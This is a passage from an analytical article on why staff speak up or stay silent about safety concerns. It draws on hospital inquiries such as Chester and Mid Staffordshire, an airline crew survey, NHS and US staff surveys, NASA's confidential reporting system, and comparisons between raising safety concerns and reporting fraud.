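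Two earlier inquiries into English hospitals also found that staff had spoken up. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, the anesthetist Stephen Bolsin began raising concerns in 1990 about deaths after heart surgery on children, and the surgery continued until 1995. The Kennedy inquiry (2001) estimated that 30 to 35 more babies had died there between 1991 and 1995 than would have died in a typical unit. At Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, the nurse Helene Donnelly repeatedly reported poor care and falsified waiting times in the emergency department. The Francis inquiry (2013) examined why so many warnings there had not led to change.

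The Bristol case was about surgeons' results, Stafford about neglect across a hospital, and Chester about suspected crime. But in each case, people who worked directly with patients warned someone with more power, and the problem went on for months or years. Ham notes that the Kennedy and Francis inquiries both criticized hospital boards. Later reports on maternity care in East Kent and in Shrewsbury and Telford described staff who felt their leaders did not respect their work, according to evidence from a former health ombudsman in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Training and regulation of managers*.

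Researchers call an organization's failure to act on a warning the *deaf effect*. The term comes from studies of failing software projects whose managers carried on despite warnings. Aled Jones and Daniel Kelly (2014) applied it to healthcare in *Deafening silence?*, arguing that people often blame silence for failures that staff had reported.

Their argument is a useful corrective, but the label covers problems that need different remedies. A warning may never reach anyone who can act, as when Challenger's launch director heard nothing of Thiokol's objection. A manager may hear a warning and disbelieve it, or believe it and protect the organization anyway. Managers may also act on a milder version of the problem than staff described, as with some of the steps at Chester. A hospital could fix the first problem by letting staff report directly to the board, but that would not fix the others.

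Reviews of the research are of limited help in showing which response to a concern is most common, because so few studies look at the person who hears it. The review by Jones and colleagues mentions executives who broke promises to act, but much of the other evidence on managers comes from inquiries.

Like accident files, inquiries rarely cover warnings that worked or warnings that were mistaken. They provide good evidence that managers sometimes fail to act on serious concerns, but not of how often this happens.

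### Why managers hesitate

A manager who hears a concern usually can't tell at first whether it is right. One senior leader told Dixon-Woods and colleagues that executives should establish the facts, talk directly to the clinician involved, and then consider whether this was a repeat offender or someone having a bad day. This is sensible when a surgeon has shouted at a nurse, but when the concern is about deliberate harm, it alerts the suspect and leaves patients exposed while the manager decides.

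Clusters of deaths are also hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 150 newborn units and each averages three deaths a year. By chance alone, each unit has about a 1.2 percent chance of eight or more deaths in a year, so on average about two of the 150 will have that many. A manager at one of those units would be right to say that the number of deaths doesn't prove anyone did anything wrong, but the number would still be a good reason to investigate quickly, especially if doctors thought the individual cases were odd.

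The managers at Chester asked for this kind of difficulty to count in their favor. In the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript of Legal representatives of Core Participants Opening Statements* (2024), their lawyer urged the inquiry to avoid hindsight bias and said that written records can't convey what working there was like. That is fair, and Ham also describes the cause of the deaths as uncertain when the board met. But hindsight can't explain everything, because the consultants voiced their fears at the time. The Independent's *Lucy Letby inquiry live* (2024) reports that the former managers also apologized for the "significant delay" in alerting the police.

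Workload probably contributed too. General Gordon Messenger, who had co-written a report on NHS leadership, testified that staff faced "eye-watering pressure". Thirlwall notes that the hospital's annual reports strongly emphasized finance. Executives who spend most of their time on budgets and staffing may find it hard to recognize a warning unlike their usual problems.

Suspicion also makes it hard to be honest with families. Doctors in England have a *duty of candor*, which means they should tell patients or relatives when something has gone wrong. At a hearing of the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), a lawyer asked what doctors who suspected a colleague could tell bereaved parents when nobody had fully investigated. The doctors might accuse an innocent nurse or compromise a police investigation if they said too much, but they would mislead the parents if they said too little. Thirlwall nevertheless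 called it "reprehensible" that the hospital kept parents uninformed for years.

### "Suspicion is enough"

Thirlwall says managers shouldn't try to resolve the uncertainty before protecting patients. *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026) reports her finding that nobody at the hospital seemed to have understood that safeguarding action "does not require colleagues to be sure of guilt".

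The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Recommendations* propose a one-page protocol for managers on suspicions of deliberate harm, which NHS England is supposed to distribute by March 31, 2027. Managers would have to act immediately on any suspicion raised in good faith, even if they don't believe it or the person raising it is unsure. They could take no further action only if the concern was obviously irrational or malicious, and they would have to record that judgment. Moving the suspected person away from patients would probably be an early step.

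This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced the night before the Challenger launch. A manager who wanted to leave the nurse on the ward would have to show that the consultants' suspicion was baseless, rather than the consultants having to show that she was dangerous.

Some innocent people will suffer as a result. Suppose only one in 50 such suspicions is correct, and moving a guilty person promptly saves one life. The protocol would then remove 49 innocent clinicians from their work for every life it saved. Many people would accept that if investigations took two weeks and colleagues saw the move as routine. It would be harder to accept if investigations took a year and ended careers, so the protocol will work much better if the hospital can investigate quickly.

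The protocol could also affect whether people speak at all. In the inequality from the first section, it raises e, the chance that speaking changes the outcome, because managers have to respond. But it may also raise C, the personal burden of speaking. A nurse with a vague worry might keep it to herself if she knows mentioning it will probably get a colleague removed from the ward. Thirlwall partly addresses this by recommending that every hospital employee's contract include a duty to follow the protocol. Nobody has yet tested which effect is larger.

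*Thirlwall Inquiry* (Lowden, 2026) reports that Thirlwall also criticized the NHS's "no blame" culture. Research on psychological safety shows that people report mistakes more readily when they don't expect punishment, but a policy designed for honest mistakes can make it harder to consider that a death was caused deliberately. Staff already find it easier to raise system problems than a colleague's conduct, and a strong no-blame culture could widen that gap. Hospitals could keep the policy for ordinary errors and still tell staff plainly what to do if they suspect deliberate harm.

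Another recommendation would give hospitals a predetermined route for taking worrying patterns in their data to senior management. The response would then depend less on whether a particular executive trusts a particular consultant. Thirlwall also wants hospital boards to monitor all deaths of babies and children, so that directors would see the numbers without waiting for someone to complain.

It is uncertain whether hospitals will carry all this out. In its closing submission to the inquiry, the Department of Health and Social Care (2025) acknowledged many cases in which governments had accepted an inquiry's recommendations without getting the change they expected. The first deaths that troubled the consultants at Chester came 28 months after the Francis inquiry published its report on Mid Staffordshire in February 2013.

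## Surveys and reporting systems: how much goes unsaid

Unlike the inquiries into Bristol and Chester, surveys also reach people whose concerns never led to a disaster.

### One airline's crews

For *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members of a European airline. The crew members reported staying silent in half of the situations in which they could have spoken up. According to HuffPost, the airline had a good safety history and trained its crews well above the industry standard.

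The sample included cabin crew, who sometimes see things the pilots can't. In January 1989, an engine failed on a British Midland flight from London to Belfast, and the pilots shut down the wrong one. According to HuffPost, passengers and flight attendants could see flames from the failing engine but didn't tell the pilots. The failing engine gave out as the plane approached the airport, and 47 people died.

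*Speaking Up?* (2017), a blog's summary of the airline survey, gives the results by rank. Crew members rated how often they had spoken up about safety, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They also recalled a time when they had kept quiet and gave their reasons, often more than one:

| Rank | People | Average rating | Most common reasons for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 261 | 87 | Damaging relationships (53%), negative effect on others (24%), conflict between efficiency and safety (21%) |
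| First officer | 334 | 31 | Damaging relationships (43%), futility (33%), a negative label (29%) |
| Purser (chief flight attendant) | 307 | 28 | Conflict between efficiency and safety (70%), punishment (67%), time pressure (41%) |
| Flight attendant | 849 | 58 | Punishment (81%), futility (51%), damaging relationships (42%) |

The average across all 1,751 people is 52, but it falls to 46 without the captains, who have nobody above them on the plane to challenge. When captains keep quiet, it is often to avoid embarrassing the first officer.

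HuffPost reports that at least 48 percent of crew members had stayed silent on one or more occasions. That seems to be a misreading, since 48 percent is the share of situations in which crew members stayed silent, having spoken up in the other 52 percent. The share of crew members who had ever stayed silent must be much higher.

Even "half of all situations" is approximate if it comes from averaging people's ratings. Suppose 90 crew members each had one concern and voiced it, while 10 others each had 10 concerns and voiced none. The average rating would be 90 percent, but the crew would have voiced only 90 of their 190 concerns, or 47 percent.

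The reasons people gave for staying silent also don't match how often they spoke up. Flight attendants were far more likely than first officers to mention punishment (81 percent compared with 23 percent) and also more likely to mention futility, yet they said they spoke up almost twice as often. All else being equal, the inequality from the first section implies that they would speak up less. But each person was explaining one silence they remembered, so the answers don't measure how many other times people stayed silent. Flight attendants may also have more small concerns that are easy to raise, such as a bag blocking an exit.

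Research on employees in general suggests that they stay silent more because they think speaking up is futile than because they are afraid. At this airline, the reasons varied by rank. Pursers and flight attendants cited punishment more often than futility. First officers cited damaged relationships more often than futility, and futility more often than punishment. No captain cited punishment or futility.

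The pursers' low rate of speaking up could have an outsized effect because they link the cabin to the cockpit. If a flight attendant's concern had to go through the purser, and both spoke up at their average rates, it would reach the pilots about 16 percent of the time (0.58 × 0.28). This is a rough illustration, since flight attendants can also contact the cockpit themselves. These figures come from a single airline, and Bienefeld and Grote wanted others to repeat the study elsewhere.

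### Where the 44 percent comes from

The often-cited estimate that people voice about 44 percent of their safety concerns comes from the 2019 review by Noort and colleagues. Twenty-four of the 50 studies they reviewed gave some measure of how much people spoke up. The reviewers converted each measure to a percentage and averaged them, giving larger studies more weight. For studies that tested a training program or other intervention, they used only the figures from before it.

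The conversion makes the result hard to interpret. Many researchers in this field use rating scales, and Noort and colleagues converted each rating to a percentage based on its position on the scale. A score of 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 became 87.5 percent, because (4.5 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.875. By the same formula, a nurse who circles 3 for "I make suggestions about how safety can be improved" would count as having voiced 50 percent of her concerns, even if she had none that year. On this scale, 44 percent corresponds to a score of about 2.8, a little below the midpoint.

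The review gives a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, which seems too small to be the spread between studies. In one of those studies, the surgery experiment, the encouraged and discouraged students differed by 52 points. The 4 points are probably the uncertainty in the average, and they don't include any error from the conversion.

In their later study of cockpit recordings, Noort and colleagues test their own result against this figure and find a very large difference. Their statistics match a comparison between 44 percent of concerns and the 99 percent of flights on which someone spoke up.

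Both figures could be true of the same pilots. Suppose a crew has eight concerns during a flight and has a 44 percent chance of voicing each one. The crew will voice at least one on 99 percent of such flights (1 − 0.56⁸), even though it withholds more than half of its concerns overall. To find out whether pilots in real danger are more outspoken than people in surveys, researchers would need to know how many concerns those pilots had, and they can't learn that from the recordings.

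### What hospital staff expect

The largest survey on speaking up is probably the annual NHS Staff Survey in England, which 766,285 people answered in autumn 2025 (NHS, 2026). Two questions cover whether staff would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice and whether they are confident that their organization would address those concerns. Two similar questions cover concerns of any kind.

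The 2025 results below come from Patient Safety Learning (2026) and Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published*, and the 2024 results mostly from the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025). The oldest figures are from HSJ, in an article that appears to cover the 2021 survey:

| Answer | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure raising concerns about unsafe practice | 74.9% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
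| Confident the organization would address them | 59.4% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 15.5 | 14.7 | 15.6 |
| Safe to speak up about anything | 62% | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| Confident the organization would address it | – | 49.5% | 47.6% |

The answers on clinical safety seem to be getting slowly worse, though Patient Safety Learning, a charity, describes them as fairly consistent over five years and the National Guardian's Office calls the overall culture stagnant. Confidence that the organization would act on unsafe practice fell by 1.3 points in the latest year and by about four since 2021. With this many respondents, chance can't plausibly explain a fall of that size. HSJ reported that the share who felt secure had risen by nearly five points since 2017, but most of that gain has now gone.

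The National Guardian's Office calls the difference between the two answers the "action gap". In 2025, between 16 and 45 percent of respondents felt secure about raising a concern but weren't confident that anyone would address it. The range is wide because the published totals don't show how each person answered both questions. Like the nurse in the first section whose doctor seldom checks a dose, these people may stay silent even when they have little to lose by speaking up.

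Staff seem to doubt the organization more than their own boss. Almost seven in ten told the NHS that their immediate manager takes effective action to help with problems they face. Scores on three of the four questions about managers' listening and support reached five-year highs in 2025, while confidence in the organization was falling. The questions differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a ward manager who listens well may still lack the power to fix a problem, for example by hiring another nurse.

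Organizations also seem better at asking for reports than at responding to them. Patient Safety Learning notes that 86 percent of staff said their organization encourages them to report errors, near misses and incidents, but 39 percent did not agree that they get feedback about the changes that follow. Some organizations may have made changes without telling the people who filed the reports, and those people could easily conclude that reporting was pointless.

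Results also vary widely around the national averages. In community trusts, which provide care outside hospitals, 76 percent of staff said their organization acts to stop reported errors from happening again, compared with 55 percent in ambulance trusts. The Nuffield Trust's *Safety culture in the NHS* reports that 81 percent of nurses and midwives felt secure raising concerns about unsafe practice in 2024, well above the figure for all staff. The National Guardian's Office found that long-serving staff were less confident about speaking up than newer ones. Experience may have made them less confident, though people who joined decades ago could also differ in other ways.

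### The American figures

AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, collects staff surveys from hospitals every two years. Its 2024 report covers 284,036 staff in 445 hospitals. AONL, an association of nurse leaders, summarizes the results in *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. Eighty percent of respondents gave favorable answers about whether supervisors consider safety suggestions, avoid encouraging shortcuts and address safety concerns. Only 64 percent did so about whether staff who make mistakes are treated fairly and supported, and whether the hospital tries to learn from the mistakes.

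The figures for listening to concerns, 80 percent in American hospitals and 55 percent in English ones, are not directly comparable. The American figure combines three questions about supervisors, while the English one is about the whole organization. The English question about immediate managers is a closer match, and the difference there is only about ten points.

The samples differ too. Every NHS trust has to take part in the English survey, but American hospitals choose whether to submit their results, as AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* explains. A hospital with a poor score may choose not to submit it. AHRQ scheduled the next round of submissions for June 2026, and it will also be voluntary.

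### Memory, pride and missing answers

Neither hospital survey measures how many concerns go unvoiced. The NHS asks whether people *would* feel secure raising a concern, and many who say yes may not have had a serious one in years. Someone who generally feels secure may also stay silent when a particular surgeon is operating.

The airline survey did ask about past behavior, but people forget. A flight attendant who argued with a captain will probably remember it for years. If she noticed something odd, said nothing and the flight landed safely, she may have forgotten it by the next day, which would make her rating for speaking up too high. Her rating can also be too low if her silence ended in a near miss that she can't stop thinking about. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

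Anonymity doesn't fully stop people from exaggerating how often they speak up, and Noort and colleagues suggest in their review that it could even inflate the answers. An anonymous respondent can claim to be outspoken without taking the social risk of speaking up. Captains may have rated themselves at 87 partly out of pride, since they are responsible for the flight.

Respondents also have to decide what counts as speaking up. In a laboratory experiment with 404 people, reported in *The sounds of safety silence*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) distinguished five ways of voicing a concern: giving information, asking a question, telling someone to stop, urging caution and hinting. One first officer might remember asking "are we a bit high?" as speaking up and another might remember it as losing his nerve, and a rating from 0 to 100 can't distinguish these interpretations.

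The NHS survey's response rate was 49 percent in 2025, down from 51 percent the year before. The NHS adjusts its results for the size of each trust and its mix of occupations, but it can't adjust for how staff who don't respond feel about speaking up. If only 45 percent of nonrespondents were confident that their organization would address unsafe practice, the figure for all staff would be about 50 percent instead of 55. Staff who think nobody acts on what they say have an obvious reason to skip the survey, though the bias could run the other way if angry staff are keener to fill it in.

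### NASA's confidential reports

Reporting systems collect concerns as they arise, so they depend less on memory than surveys do. The best-known in aviation is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs and the FAA, the aviation regulator, pays for. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The first officer had complained that the altimeter was "jumping around", but the captain, who was trying to see the ground, didn't acknowledge it. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

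The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and others can now send it reports, which it handles like this:

1. Analysts at NASA read the report and may phone the reporter for more detail.
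2. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, stamped with the date, and the reporter keeps it as proof of filing.
3. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database.
4. If the report describes a hazard that needs attention, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else could fix it.

NASA does not give this protection to reports of accidents or crimes, which it passes on with the names attached.

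Reporters also get some protection from punishment. The FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence against the person who sent it, except in cases involving an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person filed a report within ten days of committing or discovering it. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, was the person's first in five years, and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

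ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since it began. These numbers can't show how common a hazard is. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude has a strong personal reason to report it, while one who is worried about a confusing runway sign gains only the chance of getting it fixed. Two pilots may also file separate reports of the same event.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System does more to protect people who report problems than to get the problems fixed. NASA can send out an alert but can't order an airline or the FAA to act. Reports also arrive after the flight, so they may help the next crew but not a first officer in the air whose captain is ignoring a warning.

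### England's speak-up guardians

English hospitals have *Freedom to Speak Up guardians*, whom staff can approach when they don't want to go through their manager or have already tried that without success. NHS trusts began appointing them after a 2015 review by Robert Francis, who had also led the Mid Staffordshire inquiry. Unlike ASRS, a guardian can talk to the person who raised the concern, take the concern to senior managers and find out what they did about it. But the guardian usually works for the same organization as those managers.

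Guardians handled about 7,000 cases in the year to March 2018, 20,000 in the year to March 2022 and more than 38,000 in the year to March 2025. But in the year to March 2024, fewer than a fifth of cases involved patient safety, and complaints about colleagues' behavior were more common.

The National Guardian's Office trained the guardians, published the case numbers and reviewed how organizations handled concerns. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review led by Penny Dash recommended abolishing the office and moving its functions elsewhere, and the government agreed. The plan did not abolish the guardians, but they could find it harder to challenge their own executives without an outside body to support them. The office never had the power to force a hospital to act.

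Cases nearly doubled between the year to March 2022 and the year to March 2025, while the staff survey showed people becoming slightly less confident that their organizations would act. Cases may have risen because more staff had heard of the guardians, because more had lost faith in their managers and gone to a guardian instead, or because working conditions had worsened, and the number of cases alone doesn't show which.

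### When more reports are good news

Edmondson's 1996 study of drug errors, in which two nurses at the same hospital described opposite reactions to mistakes, compared eight hospital units. She expected units with better leadership and closer teamwork to have fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. She began to suspect that these teams weren't making more mistakes but were more willing to talk about them, which made the mistakes easier to find. A research assistant who didn't know the error rates then observed the units and interviewed staff. The units he judged most open were largely the ones with the highest recorded error rates.

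Eight units are very few, and the open ones could also have had sicker patients who needed more drugs. But the explanation is plausible, and simple arithmetic shows how misleading a count of reports can be. With invented numbers:

| Ward | Errors in a year | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful ward | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Open ward | 60 | 50% | 30 |

The open ward is safer but files three times as many reports, so a hospital that rewarded wards for having few reports would reward the fearful one. If a new manager made the fearful ward more open, so that errors fell to 80 and staff reported 30 percent of them, its reports would rise from 10 to 24. An executive who looked only at the number of reports would think the ward had become more dangerous.

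To tell whether a rise in reports means more errors or more openness, a hospital needs a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. It could have pharmacists check a random sample of drug charts each month. If they find fewer errors while reports go up, staff are probably becoming more open. If both go up, the ward may be getting worse. The severity of the reports gives a weaker clue, because staff can hide a near miss much more easily than a death. If reports of near misses double and serious injuries stay level, more trust is the more likely explanation.

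Guardian cases are harder to check in this way. A pharmacist can find a wrong dose on a chart, but no chart records a nurse's worry that a colleague is too tired to work safely.

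## How raising a safety concern differs from reporting fraud

Employers and governments often use the same hotlines and laws for safety concerns and reports of fraud, and call both *whistleblowing*. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008) defines whistleblowing as a member of an organization disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to someone who might be able to act. Fraud always fits this definition, but a safety concern may not, because a machine can be dangerous without anyone having done anything illegitimate.

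### Two reports from one hospital

In an invented example, a hospital billing clerk finds that her employer charged the government for 200 scans that were never done. A nurse there suspects that a new model of infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, occasionally delivers far too much.

| | False bills | Suspect pump |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone do wrong? | Yes, if the billing was deliberate | Perhaps nobody |
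| When does the harm occur? | It already has | It may happen to a future patient |
| What evidence is there? | Bills with no matching scans | Two odd readings |
| How soon must someone act? | Within weeks or months | Before the next patient |
| Whom should she tell? | An auditor, or anyone except the suspect | Whoever is about to use the pump, then a manager |
| Who could suffer? | Taxpayers, each by a tiny amount | A few patients, badly |
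| Will events show who was right? | Probably, once someone checks the records | Perhaps never |

A hospital clerk who suspects billing fraud can spend a month copying records before she tells anyone. More false bills may go out in that time, but the hospital can repay the money. If a nurse waits a month to report a faulty pump, patients may be harmed. Suppose the pump gives an overdose once in every 2,000 uses, and the hospital uses this model 600 times a month. If she spends the month gathering evidence, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one patient gets an overdose (1 − 0.9995⁶⁰⁰). There is a 74 percent chance that no overdose occurs, which would leave her without one to cite as evidence even though she was right about the pump.

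Testing the pump wouldn't easily settle the nurse's concern, because an engineer would need about 6,000 trials without a fault to be 95 percent confident that the pump fails less than once in 2,000 uses. An auditor can settle the clerk's suspicion by comparing 200 bills with the scanner's records. If the hospital withdraws the pumps as soon as the nurse speaks up, her manager will know what the replacements cost, but nobody may ever learn whether the old pumps would have hurt anyone.

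The clerk and the nurse also have reason to tell different people. If the clerk warned the person behind the false bills, he would have time to destroy the records. The nurse can protect the patient most quickly by warning the colleague who is about to start the pump. The clerk can stay anonymous by writing to an auditor, but a nurse can't tell a doctor to stop without revealing who she is.

These contrasts are typical but have exceptions. A colleague can check within seconds whether a syringe holds the wrong dose, while accountants can argue for years over whether a company misstated its profits.

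### Where the two merge

If a drug pump's manufacturer knew the pump was causing overdoses but told hospitals it was safe, a nurse's concern about the pump would also be evidence of fraud. The falsified waiting times at Stafford Hospital were similar, because they hid how long emergency patients were waiting for care.

A hazard and a breach of the rules can also be the same event. The US Office of Special Counsel (OSC) receives disclosures from federal employees. Its *Whistleblower Disclosures Improve Jet Fuel Safety at Marine Corps Base* (2016) describes a Navy installation that failed to test jet fuel and aircraft refueling equipment properly. Someone who noticed could report the poor testing without having to show that the fuel was bad.

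Presenting a hazard as wrongdoing can make it harder to discuss. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that hospital staff raise system problems more easily than a colleague's conduct. A manager who might calmly discuss a faulty pump may become defensive and question a nurse's motives if she accuses somebody of a cover-up. Near and Miceli, in *Organizational Dissidence*, give the example of a disgruntled employee who tells the press about a safety flaw at a nuclear plant. People could attribute the report to resentment or dismiss the flaw as a technicality.

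When one person raises both safety concerns and fraud or corruption, it is hard to tell which caused any retaliation. POGO, an American group that campaigns against government corruption, describes the case of Gene McCarty, who worked on refueling planes for the Mississippi Air National Guard. He reported unsafe maintenance and had also cooperated with an investigation into corruption among senior officers. The Guard refused to re-enlist him in 2006. POGO thinks the evidence points to retaliation, but investigators didn't substantiate his claim. Even if POGO is right, the Guard could have been retaliating for either his safety report or his help with the corruption investigation.

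### Do people report hazards less often than theft?

If safety concerns are harder to prove and easier to dismiss, people might be expected to report them less often than fraud. Near, Rehg and colleagues (2004), in *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?*, looked at this among employees of a large US military base:

| More likely to be reported | Less likely to be reported |
|---|---|
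| Mismanagement | Safety problems |
| Sexual harassment | Stealing |
| Unspecified legal violations | Waste |
| | Discrimination |

The study lists safety problems and stealing in the same column, so it gives no sign of a sharp difference between them. For each type of wrongdoing, the main reason people gave for not reporting it was that they thought nothing could be done.

The survey probably drew many replies but missed most of the employees. INFORMS, which published a later paper by the same four researchers, describes what appears to be the same survey, of a military unit in the Midwest with 9,900 employees. Two-thirds were civilians, and 3,288 people replied. If people who thought reporting was pointless also saw no point in answering the questionnaire, the survey would understate how common that belief was.

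The Australian study that Brown edited allows a more direct comparison. Researchers surveyed 7,663 employees at 118 public agencies and listed 38 kinds of wrongdoing. Each person picked the most serious kind they had direct evidence of in the past two years and said whether they had formally reported it. The published percentages imply roughly these reporting rates:

| Most serious wrongdoing seen | People | Share who reported it |
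|---|---|---|
| Endangering public health or safety | 60 | 58% |
| Sexual harassment | 155 | 54% |
| Theft of money | 169 | 52% |
| Dangerous or harmful working conditions | 121 | 49% |
| False or inflated expense claims | 54 | 42% |
| Waste or mismanagement of resources | 291 | 30% |
| Private use of the agency's facilities | 315 | 29% |

The reporting rate was 52 percent for the two safety categories combined and 49 percent for theft of money and false claims together, a difference that chance could easily produce. The rate for the broader category of "misconduct for material gain" was only 38 percent, but that category includes private use of the agency's facilities, which many people presumably consider minor. Comparing it with the safety rate would therefore misleadingly suggest that employees care much more about public safety than about money.

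Safety reports and fraud reports differ more in who made them. Brown and colleagues separated out people who were probably just doing their job, such as managers reporting their own subordinates. These people made about half of the reports of stolen money and false claims, but only about a sixth of the safety reports. Without them, the reporting rate is 47 percent for safety and 32 percent for money. This suggests that ordinary employees may be more willing to report a hazard than a theft. However, the calculation removes managers who reported something and keeps any who stayed silent, and the researchers didn't set out to test this difference.

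The rates probably also overstate how often people report hazards in general. About 350 of the employees had seen someone endanger public health or safety, but only about 60 called it the most serious thing they had seen. The survey doesn't show how often the rest reported it.

The study also classed dangerous working conditions as a workplace grievance, along with bullying and unfair dismissal, and left such grievances out of its count of public-interest whistleblowers. An employee who reported a gas leak in a public waiting room would count as a whistleblower, but one who reported the same leak in a staff room might not.

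A much larger survey, ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023), covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries. ECI, an American organization that promotes ethics programs, found that 72 percent of those who saw misconduct reported it. This figure combines 26 types of misconduct, so it can't be used to compare how often people report safety concerns and fraud.

### Differences within fraud

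Fraud is too varied for a single reporting rate to be very useful. In *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing*, Somers and Casal (2011) studied management accountants, focusing on financial fraud. Even within that category, the type of wrongdoing affected how likely the accountants were to report it and was related to how serious they thought it was.

The study of accountants found no relationship between the type of wrongdoing and retaliation, whereas Near and colleagues found that the extent of retaliation did depend on the type. One possible explanation is that the accountants' cases were more alike. If managers react similarly to most kinds of financial fraud but differently to a harassment complaint, only the study that covered both would find a difference.

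Evidence and seriousness may matter more than whether a problem involves safety or money. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organizations and found that people were more likely to report wrongdoing if it was serious or if they had convincing evidence of it. *When do people whistle-blow?* (Fradera, 2012) summarizes a later analysis of 3,288 questionnaires from a military base, which also found that stronger evidence led to more reporting. People in that study were more likely to report problems in their own area of expertise. A finance specialist, for example, may have influence over a budget irregularity but little over age discrimination.

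These findings suggest that people are more likely to report some hazards than others. The nurse has the expertise to judge the pump but only weak evidence, so she may stay silent. A mechanic who finds a cracked part has the expertise and strong evidence, and will probably report it. If so, grouping all safety problems together could hide large differences between them.

A more basic limitation of the surveys is that the researchers asked about wrongdoing. A nurse would have no reason to mention a pump that failed through nobody's fault, so the surveys leave out many of the safety concerns that differ most from fraud.

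### What people say would make them report

The US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals, asked employees in 2010 what would matter to them if they were deciding whether to report an illegal or wasteful activity. About 42,000 people answered the survey, a 58 percent response rate. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) gives these results, among others:

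| Consideration | Share who called it important |
|---|---|
| The activity might endanger people's lives | 97% |
| It was serious in terms of cost to the government | 92% |
| Something would be done to correct it | 90% |
| The recipient would keep their identity confidential | 80% |
| They would have protection from reprisal | 62% |
| They could receive a cash award | 16% |

Danger to life ranked first in the survey, far ahead of protection or reward. But a serious cost to the government was only five points behind, so the answers don't show that people treat safety very differently from a large fraud. Respondents also rated each consideration separately, so the survey would not show whether someone who called both lives and costs important cared much more about lives.

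In response to another question, 74 percent said concern about having enough proof would affect their decision to at least some extent. Fewer said the same about a belief that nothing would be done (54 percent) or a fear that their employer would suspend, demote or fire them (37 percent). The concern about proof probably discourages reports of possible future harm more than reports of past fraud, because less evidence exists before anything has gone wrong. MSPB didn't ask about the two kinds of report separately.

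What people say they would do can be very different from what they do. Only 11 percent of respondents had seen an illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, and fewer than 5 percent of those said the most serious one was a danger to public health or safety. That is about one respondent in 200, so almost everyone who said a danger to life would influence them was imagining the situation. They probably imagined a clear danger, but real hazards are often ambiguous. Many people would also be embarrassed to admit that they would be influenced by money or unmoved by a danger to life.

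Of those who had seen wrongdoing of any kind, 35 percent said they hadn't reported it. Brown's book gives a similar contrast, from two separate studies, between what people say they would do and what they do. When Brennan and Kelly gave people a very serious invented case, 96 percent said they would report it. In the Australian survey, 53 percent of people who had seen something they considered very or extremely serious had formally reported it. Another 19 percent had dealt with it themselves or said someone else had reported it, and more than a quarter apparently did nothing.

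Dungan, Young and Waytz analyzed the MSPB survey data and found that moral concerns predicted whistleblowing better than fear of reprisal or satisfaction with rewards at work, according to Chicago Booth Review. This supports the idea that people don't report mainly for personal gain. But people can object morally to both theft and danger, so the finding doesn't show how reporting one differs from reporting the other.

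### Rewards and protection from penalty

The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone has defrauded it. The person who brings the case usually receives 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. If the government recovered $200,000 for the false scans, the clerk could get $30,000 to $60,000. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Department of Defense Whistleblower Program* lists these lawsuits as one of several routes for whistleblowers.

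The nurse would get nothing under this law for preventing an overdose, because preventing one produces no money to share. She might get a reward if the manufacturer had lied about the pump to sell it to a government hospital, because the manufacturer's bills could then be false claims. That reward would be for exposing the lie, and its size would depend on the price of the pumps rather than the number of patients they endangered.

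Aviation uses a different incentive. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation to NASA's confidential system can avoid a fine or suspension. This works well for safety concerns because the person who knows most about a mistake is often the one who made it. It would work less well for fraud, because a thief could steal for years and then report himself to escape punishment.

The inequality from the first section, p × e × H > C, shows another reason why rewards suit fraud better. A reward R that depends on being right (p) and on getting a result (e) changes it to

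p × e × (H + R) > C

Suppose R = 10 and e = 0.5. If the clerk is 90 percent sure of the fraud, the reward adds 4.5 to the left side (0.9 × 0.5 × 10). If the nurse thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a fault, it adds only 0.5. If the personal cost C is 4, the reward alone could persuade the clerk but would make little difference to the nurse. Protection from penalty lowers C whether or not the concern turns out to be right, but it helps only people who would otherwise be penalized.

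A reward that grows with the size of a fraud could also tempt someone to wait until more money has gone missing, and a similar delay in reporting a dangerous pump could kill a patient. These are reasonable arguments for treating fraud and safety concerns differently, but they aren't evidence of how people respond to rewards. The 16 percent who said a cash award would matter were describing their own motives, and some people who say money doesn't matter to them would probably accept $60,000.

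### Laws on violations and laws on danger

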